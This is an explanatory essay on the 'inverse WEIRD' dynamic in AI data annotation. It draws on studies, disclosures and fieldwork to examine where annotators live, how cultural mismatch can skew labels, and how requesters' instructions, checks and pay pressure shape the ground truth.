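# Inverse WEIRD dynamics in data annotation: when annotators in lower-income countries label content from wealthy ones

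## What the inverse WEIRD problem is

The inverse WEIRD problem concerns people in lower-income countries labelling text and images that come mostly from wealthy Western ones. For example, annotators from India labelled the American comment "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." as an expression of love. The comment is one of 58,000 posts from the discussion site Reddit in *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), and Surge AI, a company that sells annotation, listed it among the dataset's errors. A model trained on the dataset learns that label. The annotators may have missed the American sarcasm, or they may have lacked the surrounding conversation they needed to understand the comment.

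In 2010, psychologists coined the label WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) for the societies that supply most of the participants in their studies. "Lower-income" here means every country below the World Bank's high-income threshold, including India and Nigeria.

### From several answers to one ground truth

Annotation means attaching a label, a score or a preference to a piece of data so that developers can train or test a model on it. An annotator might mark a comment as toxic, draw a box around a pedestrian or pick the better of two chatbot answers. The requester, the company or research team that orders the labels, writes the instructions and decides which answers annotators can choose from. Because individuals make mistakes, requesters usually give the same item to several people and combine their answers into one, often by majority vote. Developers treat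 the resulting labels, called the ground truth, as correct when they train or score a model.

Reducing several annotators' answers to one label can discard much of what they reported. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, gives the example of a GoEmotions comment: "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Of the five annotators, one chose excitement and joy, another approval and relief, another admiration, another gratitude, and the last approval and desire. The team kept any emotion that at least two people had picked, so the final dataset labels the comment only "approval", which three of the five had not chosen, and omits the six other emotions. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, had already disputed the belief that each sentence has one correct reading. They proposed keeping the spread of answers as a record of the reasonable interpretations.

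Requesters check their labels by measuring inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same label. The raw percentage is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others, so many use Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

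The statistician Martin Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, gives made-up figures that transfer easily to annotation. Suppose annotators A and B each label 100 comments as offensive or harmless. They both call the same 10 offensive and the same 70 harmless, and disagree on the other 20, so they agree on 80%. But each labels 20 comments offensive, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If B instead called all 100 comments harmless without reading them, agreement with A would still be 80%, because A calls 80 comments harmless. Chance agreement would also be 0.80, so kappa would be zero.

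Kappa can reveal an annotator who clicks the same button all day, but not an error that careful annotators share, such as misreading a joke in the same way. James therefore treats agreement as a sign of reliability, not as an absolute measure of quality. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows how far apart two consistent groups can be. Three experts and five crowdsourced annotators had scored the same 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Each crowdsourced annotator's scores had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 that they are unrelated. The crowd's average had a correlation of only 0.01 to 0.07 with the experts' average. The groups differed in procedure as well as expertise (the experts saw one another's first-round scores), Narayanan does not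 identify the cause of the gap, and the study does not compare countries. It is still relevant here because a requester who hires every annotator in one place can only measure agreement within that group.

### A critique of psychology, turned round

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, criticised psychologists for generalising about all people from narrow samples. They cited a count of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, home to 12% of the world's population. The United States alone supplied 68%. Many of these participants were undergraduates on psychology courses. Researchers had assumed, without saying so, that "one adult human sample is pretty much the same as the next". Henrich and colleagues reviewed experiments that compared populations on matters such as fairness,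 cooperation, spatial reasoning and moral reasoning, and found considerable variation, with WEIRD participants often at the extreme. They took no position on the causes and expected humans everywhere to share a great deal, but argued that samples like these could not show which findings were universal.

In *Discipline and Label*, Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this criticism of psychology to annotation and found the positions reversed. Psychologists generalize from a few WEIRD people to all of humanity, whereas annotators mostly outside WEIRD societies judge photographs, videos and text that come mostly from inside them. Companies then use the resulting models on people in WEIRD countries, among others. Smart and colleagues called the slant that this could produce an "inverse WEIRD dynamic". They contrasted it with the slant that language models pick up from their largely Western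 training text, so the same chatbot could in principle take one slant from its text and another from its labels.

Their argument begins with hiring, where requesters tend to treat annotators as interchangeable, on the assumption that any competent person could have given the same answer. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, compare this to factory piecework and report that requesters often choose annotators by quality scores and pay little attention to their background. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and describe much the same practice, in which requesters select annotators for past accuracy, speed and low disagreement. Selecting for low disagreement screens out people who read an item differently from the rest. The three papers are not independent, because Mark Díaz and Ding Wang both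 worked on *Discipline and Label* and each worked on one of the other two. Requesters sometimes have reasons for treating annotators as interchangeable. Demszky and colleagues, for instance, cited earlier research in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotion along largely the same dimensions.

Smart and colleagues challenge the idea that annotators are interchangeable, citing evidence that social judgment varies between cultures, including what counts as offensive, how people express good or bad feelings, and what categories such as race and gender mean. Judgments can differ even between groups that are not far apart. Díaz and colleagues describe a study of images that gang-involved young people in Chicago had posted on Twitter. Social work graduate students trained for the task labelled the images quite differently from Chicagoans with ties to the community.

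If annotators are not interchangeable and social judgment varies, a label may be valid only in the place where annotators made it. Smart and colleagues compare this to a problem in laboratory psychology, where the way a student clicks on red squares may reveal little about everyday behavior such as cooking dinner. Developers generalize in a similar way when they train a model on a small group's answers and then use it to classify millions of other people.

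The leap does damage only under two conditions, which Smart and colleagues leave open. First, culture has to matter to the item being labeled, as it plausibly does for a joke but hardly at all for the outline of a lorry. Second, annotators from the same place have to err in the same direction, because unrelated individual misreadings mostly cancel out when a requester combines several answers.

Smart and colleagues raise the inverse effect in two paragraphs, under a heading phrased as a question, and do not measure it. Their paper is a work of social theory, with no dataset, experiment or comparison of annotators from different countries. Their wording is suitably cautious. They write of a "likely possibility" and say elsewhere that more misunderstanding of unfamiliar material "seems intuitive to expect". Even their premise that most annotators work in the Global South rests on limited figures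 because, as they acknowledge, statistics on annotators are often proprietary.

### Two opposite predictions

The word "inverse" suggests that labels will lean towards the annotators' culture. An annotator in Hyderabad interprets an American post using local reading habits, and where those differ from American ones, the label will differ too. If a model is trained on enough of these labels, its decisions about Americans would partly reflect those habits.

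Much of the rest of *Discipline and Label* suggests instead that requesters shape the labels. Technologists in WEIRD countries typically write the instructions and choose the categories, which for race and gender often follow the census. Requesters or their in-house staff often supply the reference answers for training annotators. Annotators seldom have a way to object, and they guess what the requester wants to hear. The risk of not being paid encourages this guessing. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of annotators on crowdsourcing platforms had had work rejected or gone unpaid. Munir and colleagues use the term "performative alignment" for annotators who suppress their own view to avoid losing pay. If this pressure outweighs annotators' own views, labels will lean towards the requesters' views, and moving the work abroad will change its cost more than the labels. Smart and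 colleagues also conclude that where requesters impose WEIRD values on annotators, the ground truth "would equal WEIRD values".

They describe a mixture, in a "Frankenstein form", of the annotators' cultural biases, habits of recognition and guesses about the requester, without choosing between the two outcomes. This description is believable, but almost any result would fit it.

A sharper test would give the same items and instructions to annotators in a lower-income country and to annotators from the place where the content originated. If the labels reflect the annotators' own culture, the two groups should differ consistently in the same direction. If the labels mostly reflect the requester's view, the groups should give much the same labels and differ only when asked for their personal opinions.

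Studies do not always include annotators from the group the content comes from. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) used annotators in India and Nigeria to judge texts that included stories from a Reddit fiction-writing forum. The study recruited in two countries because culture might affect the reading, and each set of three texts received one judgment from each country. This design can show how Indian and Nigerian readers differ from each other, but not how both differ from the forum's users.

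A change in the labels can also have more than one explanation. Smart and colleagues describe an experiment by Maarten Sap and colleagues on annotators' tendency to mark Black American English as toxic. According to Smart and colleagues, the bias disappeared when the experimenters pointed out that a text resembled that dialect. The annotators may have understood the text better, or they may have adjusted their answers to avoid appearing racist.

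### Missing knowledge, different norms, different perception

Cultural mismatch occurs when a difference between the annotator's background and the content's origin changes the label. It can arise in several ways, which need different remedies.

Missing knowledge is the easiest source of error to describe. The annotator does not know the slang, the politician or the type of joke, and would change the label if someone explained it. Annotators interviewed for *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) reported that their culture and socio-economic background helped or hindered them, especially when a text used jargon or dealt with the politics of a country they did not know. A label that results from such a gap is wrong because the writer had a specific meaning in mind. Even an annotator who is eager to give the requester's answer has to notice that the comment about cold McDonald's is a complaint. This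 kind of error could therefore persist even if requesters controlled everything else about the labels.

When norms differ, the annotator understands the item but judges it by another standard. Two people can understand a joke about a prophet and disagree about whether it is offensive. More background information may not settle their disagreement, and nobody can call either of them mistaken without first deciding whose standard the model should follow. A requester can make that decision in the instructions, so the two predictions conflict most directly over norms.

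In practice, it is hard to tell whether annotators disagree because of different norms or different knowledge. Munir and colleagues report that annotators from a region often flag exaggerated depictions of it as harmful, while outsiders may call the same depictions representative. The outsiders may not know what the region is like, or they may know and not object to the exaggeration.

Different perception would affect what the annotator sees or notices before making any judgment. Henrich and colleagues pointed to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Using results that anthropologists and psychologists had gathered in the 1960s, they compared 16 societies and argued that susceptibility to the illusion varies between populations. In annotation, different perception would most likely affect judgments such as how dark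 a skin tone looks or how angry a face appears. Evidence of this kind needs careful handling, because people in different places may see the lines the same way but understand the experimenter's question differently. A requester has the same difficulty and less information, because the annotator usually returns only a click, which is the same whether they missed a reference, took offence at it or saw something else in the picture.

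## How content from rich countries reaches annotators in poorer ones

GoEmotions used Indian annotators to label posts from an American website, but annotation as a whole may not follow that pattern. Companies rarely publish where their annotators live, and the largest counts cover all online freelancers, not just annotators. Among the few projects with a published breakdown, the share of annotators from lower-income countries ranges from 0% to 100%.

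### The route from requester to annotator

AI companies mostly reach annotators through intermediaries. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), written by the Aapti Institute for the German development agency GIZ, groups them by how they engage workers. On platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Appen, companies post tasks, and independent contractors in many countries take them on. Outsourcing firms such as Sama, in Kenya and Uganda, and CloudFactory, in Nepal, employ annotators under several layers of managers and quality auditors. Microsoft and other technology companies also run private platforms staffed by contractors from outside vendors. In September 2025, Uber began a trial offering data-labelling work to its drivers in 12 Indian cities.

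One task can pass through several intermediaries. In WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli gives the example of an American company that hands recruitment to a Chinese platform. The Chinese platform subcontracts to a Japanese one, which subcontracts to a Spanish one, which recruits people in France. Their labels then go back to the United States. The annotators in this example are in a rich country, so a long chain is not in itself evidence of an inverse WEIRD dynamic, but it does make it harder for the American company to know who did the work.

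Annotators often know just as little about the requester. In GIZ's African consultation, participants said that annotators draw boxes and outlines around objects without hearing what the dataset is for. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* describes a job on the annotation platform Telus that paid Egyptians $50 to record videos resembling security-camera footage. They were not told who wanted the videos. Missing information can change how an annotator labels a joke or an insult, because the annotator has to guess which country's conventions apply. Time pressure makes the guess worse, since it leaves little time to look up an unfamiliar name. According to GIZ, moderators and annotators report having only seconds for each item, and many must keep their accuracy at 98% or 99%.

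Intermediaries do consider annotators' backgrounds to some extent, mainly to decide who can take a job. Tech Policy Press describes another job, open to people in the United States, Argentina, Brazil, India, the Philippines and Mexico. Workers had to photograph and film their own identity documents. The fee also depended on country, with Americans paid $25 and Indians $7.

For text, annotators may only need to know the language. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe how the chipmaker NVIDIA collected some 40,000 preference ratings, in which annotators choose between two chatbot answers. For prompts in languages other than English, the vendor had to supply fluent speakers. About 2% of these annotators were in Benin, where French is the official language, so they probably rated answers in French. They could be fluent and still not recognise a reference to French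 television.

Content from one lower-income country can also reach the wrong annotators in another. A vendor that treats Swahili as a single language can send a Kenyan moderator posts in a dialect the moderator does not understand. The resulting label may be as wrong as one given to a misread American joke.

### Counting freelancers and counting annotators

The most prominent figures cover online gig workers, a group that includes freelance professionals as well as people who do small annotation tasks. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) estimated their number at 154 million to 435 million. The lower figure comes from scraping platforms and measuring their web traffic, and the higher one from an online survey in 17 countries, which drew only 956 responses from gig workers. The World Bank warned that no reliable source exists. Casilli (2023) questioned the upper figure in *Does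 the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*

Even for this wider group, the World Bank's figures do not show a majority in lower-income countries. Low- and lower-middle-income countries accounted for 18% of visitors to gig platforms and upper-middle-income countries for 22%, a total of 40%. Visitors may include clients looking to hire, so the share among workers could be higher.

UNDP's *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia* (2025) cites the Online Labour Index of the International Labour Organization and Oxford University, in which India, Bangladesh and Pakistan supply a significant share of online gig workers. The index began with English-language platforms and later added a few Spanish and Russian ones. The World Bank notes that it still covers regional platforms poorly. Because it tracks freelancing platforms, it also misses annotators employed by outsourcing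 firms such as Sama.

Counts of annotators are much patchier. Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026) presents an interactive map by Cunyan Ma, an undergraduate, which links 13 annotation companies to 141 customers and to work sites in 31 countries. Ma used the companies' delivery centres as a proxy for where annotators are and does not claim to cover the whole industry. The map can show that a country has an annotation office, but not how many people work there.

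GIZ names India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, the Philippines, Kenya, Nigeria and Venezuela among the main hubs and says an "overwhelming portion" of digital labour is in the Global South. It bases this on earlier studies and consultations in Africa and Asia, not on a headcount. In *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, Du and Okolo (2025) write only that data workers "often" live there.

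The United States also has a sizeable annotation workforce. The American union CWA describes US-based search-quality raters who work on Google products for Telus. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) estimates that nearly 200,000 people in the United States earned money from annotation in 2024, after adjusting for those who worked on several platforms. The consultancy combined its own estimate of the market's size with data from Scale AI, the large annotation company that commissioned the report.

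Nobody can work out what fraction of annotators is American without a worldwide total to compare with the 200,000. Oxford Economics puts the US share of the industry's revenue at about a third. The US share of annotators could be well below that if pay is much lower elsewhere. GIZ cites press reports that contractors working on ChatGPT earned about $15 an hour in the United States and under $2 in Kenya.

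### What developers have disclosed

Disclosures about single projects are more precise, though each covers only one group of annotators at one time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI found annotators through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, and 19 of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of the respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American by nationality. Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe accounted for 5% each.

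These percentages fit 18 respondents: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of the other seven countries. If so, 13 of the 18 came from lower-income countries. The survey asked about nationality, so some may have lived elsewhere. People who didn't respond may also have differed from those who did.

The survey also gives a small example of a requester's categories fitting annotators badly. More than half of the respondents gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, although only about four were Filipino. The published table has no South Asian category, so the Bangladeshi and Indian annotators probably chose Southeast Asian as the closest option.

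OpenAI's hiring may have reduced the influence of nationality on the labels. The company favoured candidates who agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a flexible cutoff of 75% agreement. It could not legally hire by demographic group, so it considered background only by asking candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging for sensitive speech.

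It is harder to check whether the content came from rich countries, because language is a weak guide to where a prompt comes from. An automatic classifier marked about 96% of InstructGPT's data as English, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the true figure might be 99% or more, but people in Lagos and Manila also write in English. A source such as Reddit is better evidence of American content than language is.

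Annotators on other projects had quite different backgrounds. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, surveyed 21 of its annotators, of whom 30% were Filipino, but described the group as more likely to be White and American. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers reveal, reports that Anthropic's annotators in a 2022 project were all based in the United States and that 68% were White. For Claude 3 in 2024, Anthropic wrote only that it works with several "data work platforms", which engage and manage the workers. It included a similar statement for Claude 4 in 2025. Both statements describe what the annotators did but not where they lived.

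Some recent datasets come with much more detail. Wang and colleagues list the locations of NVIDIA's annotators, more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. For general English prompts, 57% were in the United States, 17% in the United Kingdom and 11% in Canada. For code, the largest shares were in the United States (25%), India (20%) and Egypt (15%). *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test for AI agents that operate computers, used annotators from India (56%), Nigeria (24%), Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Its percentages are all multiples of four, which would fit a pool of about 25 people.

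Grouping the listed countries by the World Bank's high-income threshold gives these approximate shares:

| Source and task | Basis of the figures | Share from lower-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, chatbot answers | Nationality | 72% |
| *Decoding Alignment*, on Anthropic's 2022 project | Location | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, general English prompts | Location | 11% |
| Wang and colleagues, computer code | Location | 60% |
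| Wang and colleagues, prompts in other languages | Location | 34% |
| *OSWorld-Pro*, computer use | Country of recruitment | 100% |

Scale AI supplied the annotators for both the general English prompts and the code in NVIDIA's dataset. People in lower-income countries did much of the code rating, where what counts as a mistake doesn't depend on culture. General conversation leaves far more room for cultural mismatch, and its annotators were overwhelmingly in rich English-speaking countries. This contrast matters most for the inverse WEIRD argument, and a headcount across the whole dataset would hide it. The figures count annotators rather than labels, so a few very active people could shift the balance.

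Academic papers often omit the same details. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used a language model to extract information on 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported recruitment methods for 90% of the tasks but annotators' language proficiency for only 24%. In a sample of 72 tasks checked by hand, national origin came up so rarely that the team could not reliably measure agreement on it. Papers gave even less detail when annotators judged a model's output than when they built a dataset. A checklist that a major group of conferences introduced in 2022 brought no substantial immediate improvement.

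### Why a recorded location can be wrong

Even a complete table of annotators' countries is accurate only if annotators are in the countries listed on their accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* follows Felix, who lives in Kenya and wants to work on Outlier, a Scale AI platform. Such companies check an applicant's phone number, address, identity papers and tax number, so Felix finds a partner, Bartolome, who has Spanish residency and papers. Felix also connects through a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home, in this case in Spain. The platform then records labels made in Kenya as the work of an annotator in Spain.

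Annotators can have strong reasons to do this. One is the gap in pay, and another is that some have lost access altogether. The journalist Jon Gold, citing the news site Rest of World, reports that Scale AI's subsidiary Remotasks shut out workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan in March 2024. They saw a message that the company could not provide service in their location.

Credentials can be unreliable too. Futurism, citing documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, describes a Scale AI programme that was supposed to use experts to train Google's systems in 2023 and 2024. Contractors submitted large amounts of gibberish, and some of those the company caught returned using a VPN, which hides a user's real internet address.

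False locations are more likely to make published tables understate the share of annotators in lower-income countries than overstate it, because a person in Kenya gains from appearing to be in Spain, while a person in Spain has little reason to pretend to be in Kenya. The 11% for NVIDIA's general prompts may therefore be too low, though none of these reports estimates how many accounts are false. False locations also make comparisons between countries less reliable, since a requester who wants to know how Spaniards judge a text may unknowingly be reading Kenyan answers.

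### The shift towards specialists

As chatbots have taken on harder tasks, requesters have looked for annotators with degrees and professional experience. NVIDIA's vendor had to find people with relevant degrees for science questions and people with software engineering experience for code. Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, even though these companies had the strongest language models.

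Many of these specialists live in the United States. Oxford Economics surveyed 914 American annotators on Outlier and found that 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the US workforce, and that 84% spoke mainly English at home. These annotators are much less likely to miss an American reference than those who labeled GoEmotions. But the survey covered one platform in one country, so it cannot show how much work has moved to the United States from elsewhere.

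Specialist annotators are sometimes hired in poorer countries too. Engineers in India and Egypt rated much of NVIDIA's code, and the vendor for *OSWorld-Pro* looked for people with at least a bachelor's degree in countries that are all below the high-income threshold. GIZ notes that many annotators in the Global South are graduates who could not find suitable work at home, so education does not clearly separate them from annotators in rich countries. An engineering degree from any country prepares someone to judge code, but it does little to help them understand a joke about an American senator.

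According to GIZ, the vast majority of less specialised work, meaning large-scale annotation and content moderation, still goes to the Global South in 2026. GIZ gives no count, and no source tracks how many labels came from each country before and after 2024. The premise of the inverse WEIRD argument is therefore most plausible for moderation and bulk labelling. It looks weakest for ratings of general English conversation, where NVIDIA's figures are almost the reverse of OpenAI's 2022 figures.

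The question of where annotators live changes when a model does the labeling. OpenAI's GPT-4, rather than people, chose between answers for UltraFeedback and Nectar, two collections of preference ratings from 2023. But older human labels remain available. A developer who trains a model on GoEmotions today still gets Indian annotators' readings of Reddit comments, even if all the developer's current annotators live in Ohio.

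## How instructions limit or replace the annotator's own judgment

Annotators rarely decide freely how to label a post or a picture. The requester writes the categories, guidelines and worked examples. A platform or manager then checks the answers and can refuse to pay for those that deviate. The annotator's culture can affect the label only where these controls leave room, and the controls themselves reflect the requester's culture.

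### One post, from the category list to the pay

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied these controls on three online platforms operating in Venezuela and at an outsourcing company in Buenos Aires. Between 2019 and 2021 they collected 210 instruction documents, conducted 55 interviews with annotators, managers and requesters, and tried some of the tasks themselves. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan annotator who labelled hateful posts on a platform they call Workerhub, told them that the requester would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. Miceli and Posada do not follow that sentence through every stage, but they describe similar tasks in enough detail to reconstruct how it would probably be handled.

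One hate speech task offered only two labels, "Hate Speech" and "None". An annotator who thought a sentence was hateful from some speakers and harmless from others could not record that, because none of the three platforms let annotators add or change labels. Some tasks had a third option, such as "other" or "ambiguous", but requesters meant it mainly for errors and for items that fit neither label.

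The guidelines for that task defined hate speech as discrimination, negativity or violence directed at people because of a "protected attribute". Many of the tasks took their protected attributes from United States law. Read literally, the definition covers "kick the latinos out", since American law protects ethnicity, but not "kick the poor out", since it does not protect economic class. A Venezuelan annotator who considers contempt for the poor hateful has to set that view aside to follow the guidelines.

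The instructions then give examples of posts that do and do not count. Gonzalo said that real posts were rarely as simple as the examples, so annotators had to work out the context themselves. They often did this across a language barrier, because Workerhub's machine translations contained errors and the other two platforms gave instructions only in English. Annotators wrote Spanish guides for one another, including one for a hate speech task that began with advice on avoiding a ban.

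The platforms then checked the answers in three ways, according to the interviews and earlier research on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They showed an annotator the same item again to see if the answer changed, compared answers with labels already on file, and treated the most common answer among annotators as correct. If the label on file for Gonzalo's sentence is "None", the platform counts "Hate Speech" as a mistake, whatever the written definition implies.

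Mistakes lower an accuracy score and can lead to a ban. One set of instructions warned that people giving "low quality responses will be banned and not paid". The platforms paid out only once earnings reached a minimum of $5 to $12, and annotators banned before then lost the money. Typical earnings were about $20 a week, so a banned annotator could lose a large part of a week's income as well as future work.

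An annotator in this position has a strong reason to click "None" the next time. If they do, the dataset will contain a label that contradicts the Venezuelan annotator's own opinion and arguably the requester's written definition.

### Asking for an opinion and prescribing a rule

Part of Gonzalo's difficulty was that the task left so much to interpretation, yet answers were marked right or wrong. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that requesters should choose openly between "descriptive" tasks, which invite annotators' opinions, and "prescriptive" tasks, which give them a rule to apply. A researcher studying how beliefs about hate speech vary needs opinions, while a social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs annotators to apply that policy, including the parts they dislike.

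The question about Gonzalo's sentence could invite the annotator's opinion by asking, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Culture can influence the answer most under this wording, because the requester wants the annotator's own reaction. Annotators in Caracas and Texas can give opposite answers without either being wrong.

A rule-prescribing version might ask: "Does this post demand that people leave a place because of their ethnicity, nationality or religion? Answer yes even if it contains no slur and even if you agree with the demand." This rule removes most of the disagreement over norms, so two annotators with opposite views on immigration should both answer yes. They still have to work out what the post means, including whether the writer is serious, whether the post quotes someone else in order to criticise them, and whether "out" means out of a country or out of a football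 tournament.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much the form of the question matters. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave personal opinions. The second judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third made the same judgment with only a short definition that required a post to be abusive and aimed at a protected group. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

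| What the annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Question about personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The opinion group agreed 73.9% of the time, but its kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 67%. Detailed guidelines made a large difference, while the short definition had no detectable effect in the experiment. Annotators who had only the definition also tended to disagree about the same posts as those who gave opinions, which suggests that they relied on their own views. This matters for the tasks in Venezuela, where some requesters supplied little more than a definition and a few examples.

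Röttger and colleagues picked posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary posts. All 60 annotators were in the United Kingdom, so the experiment shows that guidelines can increase agreement among people in one country, but not whether the same guidelines would increase agreement between annotators in Lagos and London.

Good guidelines also take a lot of work. Liberman (2009), in *The Annotation Conundrum*, called agreement "shockingly low" even on simple linguistic tasks unless researchers refine the guidelines repeatedly and train annotators at length. Many datasets are made with less care. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English datasets of hate speech and other abuse and placed six somewhere between clearly asking for annotators' opinions and clearly giving them a rule to apply. In one of the six, annotators had to judge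 whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, which sounds like a rule but depends on what each annotator finds problematic.

### How annotators guess what the client wants

When the instructions don't cover a case, annotators do not necessarily rely on their own opinion. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two annotation companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, Bulgaria. They also conducted 24 interviews with annotators and managers at these and larger companies, and with staff at a computer vision firm in Berlin. The Buenos Aires company employed about 200 people, mainly from very poor neighbourhoods, and the Sofia company worked with refugees and migrants from the Middle East.

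In one project, the Buenos Aires team had unusual freedom. A large local corporation wanted annotators to count and classify the vehicles in video from a petrol station, and it let them choose the categories. They began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. They worried about not knowing what the client expected. Nati, who checked quality, said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most." A colleague, Elisabeth, recalled being certain of an interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it. Elisabeth concluded that "I had been wrong all along", rather than that the client saw the matter differently.

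The company's procedure for doubtful cases encouraged this way of thinking. An annotator took a question to a reviewer, and it could then go to a team leader, to quality control and finally to the client. Managers and staff across the companies defined quality in much the same way, as doing what the client expects.

In Sofia, annotators classified faces by ethnicity for a Bulgarian computer vision company. The client's email listed the permitted categories as Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". The list included a category that makes little sense outside the Americas but had none for Middle Eastern people, although nearly all the annotators at their company came from the Middle East. Ali, who managed the project, was surprised that the researchers thought the task might be difficult. Ali said that the email contained all the information and that no annotator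 had raised a question about it.

Miceli and colleagues conclude that annotators had come to see the client's categories as natural. That is plausible, but the interviews in Sofia were in English, which many of the annotators spoke only at a basic or intermediate level. Someone who says a task is easy may have doubts that are too hard to explain in a second language. An intern at the company similarly said that staff lacked the vocabulary to discuss race and gender with the refugees.

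Annotators in Venezuela were more openly sceptical. Miceli and Posada describe a task that offered White, African American, "Latinx or Hispanic", Asian, Indian and "Ambiguous" as the possible races of a person in a photograph. Many of the Latin American annotators they interviewed said the scheme made no sense to them, but the platform gave them no way to change it. If annotators who find a list of categories obvious and annotators who find it absurd choose from it in the same way, measuring their agreement would not reveal the difference.

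The two studies do not provide fully separate evidence, because Nati, Elisabeth and several other interviewees appear in both. Miceli and Posada also found many of the Venezuelan annotators through online worker groups and then through those annotators' acquaintances, which could have favoured people with grievances. The instruction documents, however, do not depend on anyone's memory, and they include smaller signs of an American requester. In one, "foreign language" meant any language other than English. In another, all the examples of a mail truck belonged to the US Postal Service.

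### Where annotators can change the rules

Requesters do not always impose their instructions from a distance. In *The problem with annotation*, Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli (2023) studied two French start-ups that used an annotation company in Antananarivo, Madagascar, and interviewed 26 annotation workers and eight employees of French start-ups. One start-up was developing a canteen checkout that recognises the food on a tray, and the other sold a system that alerts shop staff to possible theft. Annotators in Madagascar were therefore judging the behaviour of shoppers in wealthy countries such as France, which is close to the situation the inverse WEIRD argument describes.

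The annotators took a course that explained which of shoppers' gestures were normal and which were suspicious. They then watched clips of six to eight seconds and chose a label such as "theft" or "suspicious". One annotator said that if a child broke a bottle, the right label was "suspicious", and that shop staff would act on the alert. People might disagree about whether a child breaking a bottle warrants an alert, but the annotator did not have to decide this anew each time.

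The rules changed in response to what annotators saw. When shoppers hid products in their clothes, which no label covered, the annotators reported the problem and the start-up created a new label. At the canteen start-up, annotators took doubtful cases to their team leaders, who could raise them with the French staff on Slack. The start-up's chief executive said that the first instructions were often not very good and never covered unusual cases.

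Annotators in Madagascar thus had an influence that Gonzalo lacked on Workerhub, where annotators could not send comments to the requester. People in France still made the final decision. A supermarket manager, for example, asked the start-up to stop alerts about shopping bags because there were too many. Le Ludec and colleagues disclosed that a French start-up had given them access to its workforce and money to pay interviewees, and firms that admit researchers may treat annotators better than other firms do. Their findings still make it hard to generalise from the Venezuelan platforms to all outsourced annotation.

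### How worked examples shape the data

Fieldwork can show that annotators follow instructions, but it cannot easily measure how closely. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) measured this for the worked examples in the instructions. They examined 14 English datasets that test how well models understand language, for which annotators had written the questions after seeing a few examples from the datasets' creators. For each dataset, Parmar and colleagues identified the most common word pattern in the examples and searched for it in the annotators' questions.

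On average, 72.7% of the researchers' examples for a dataset shared one pattern, as did 60.5% of the annotators' questions. Sometimes annotators used the pattern more than the researchers had. In Quoref, a dataset about working out whom or what a text refers to, about 36% of the researchers' examples and 59% of the annotators' questions asked for a name in much the same words.

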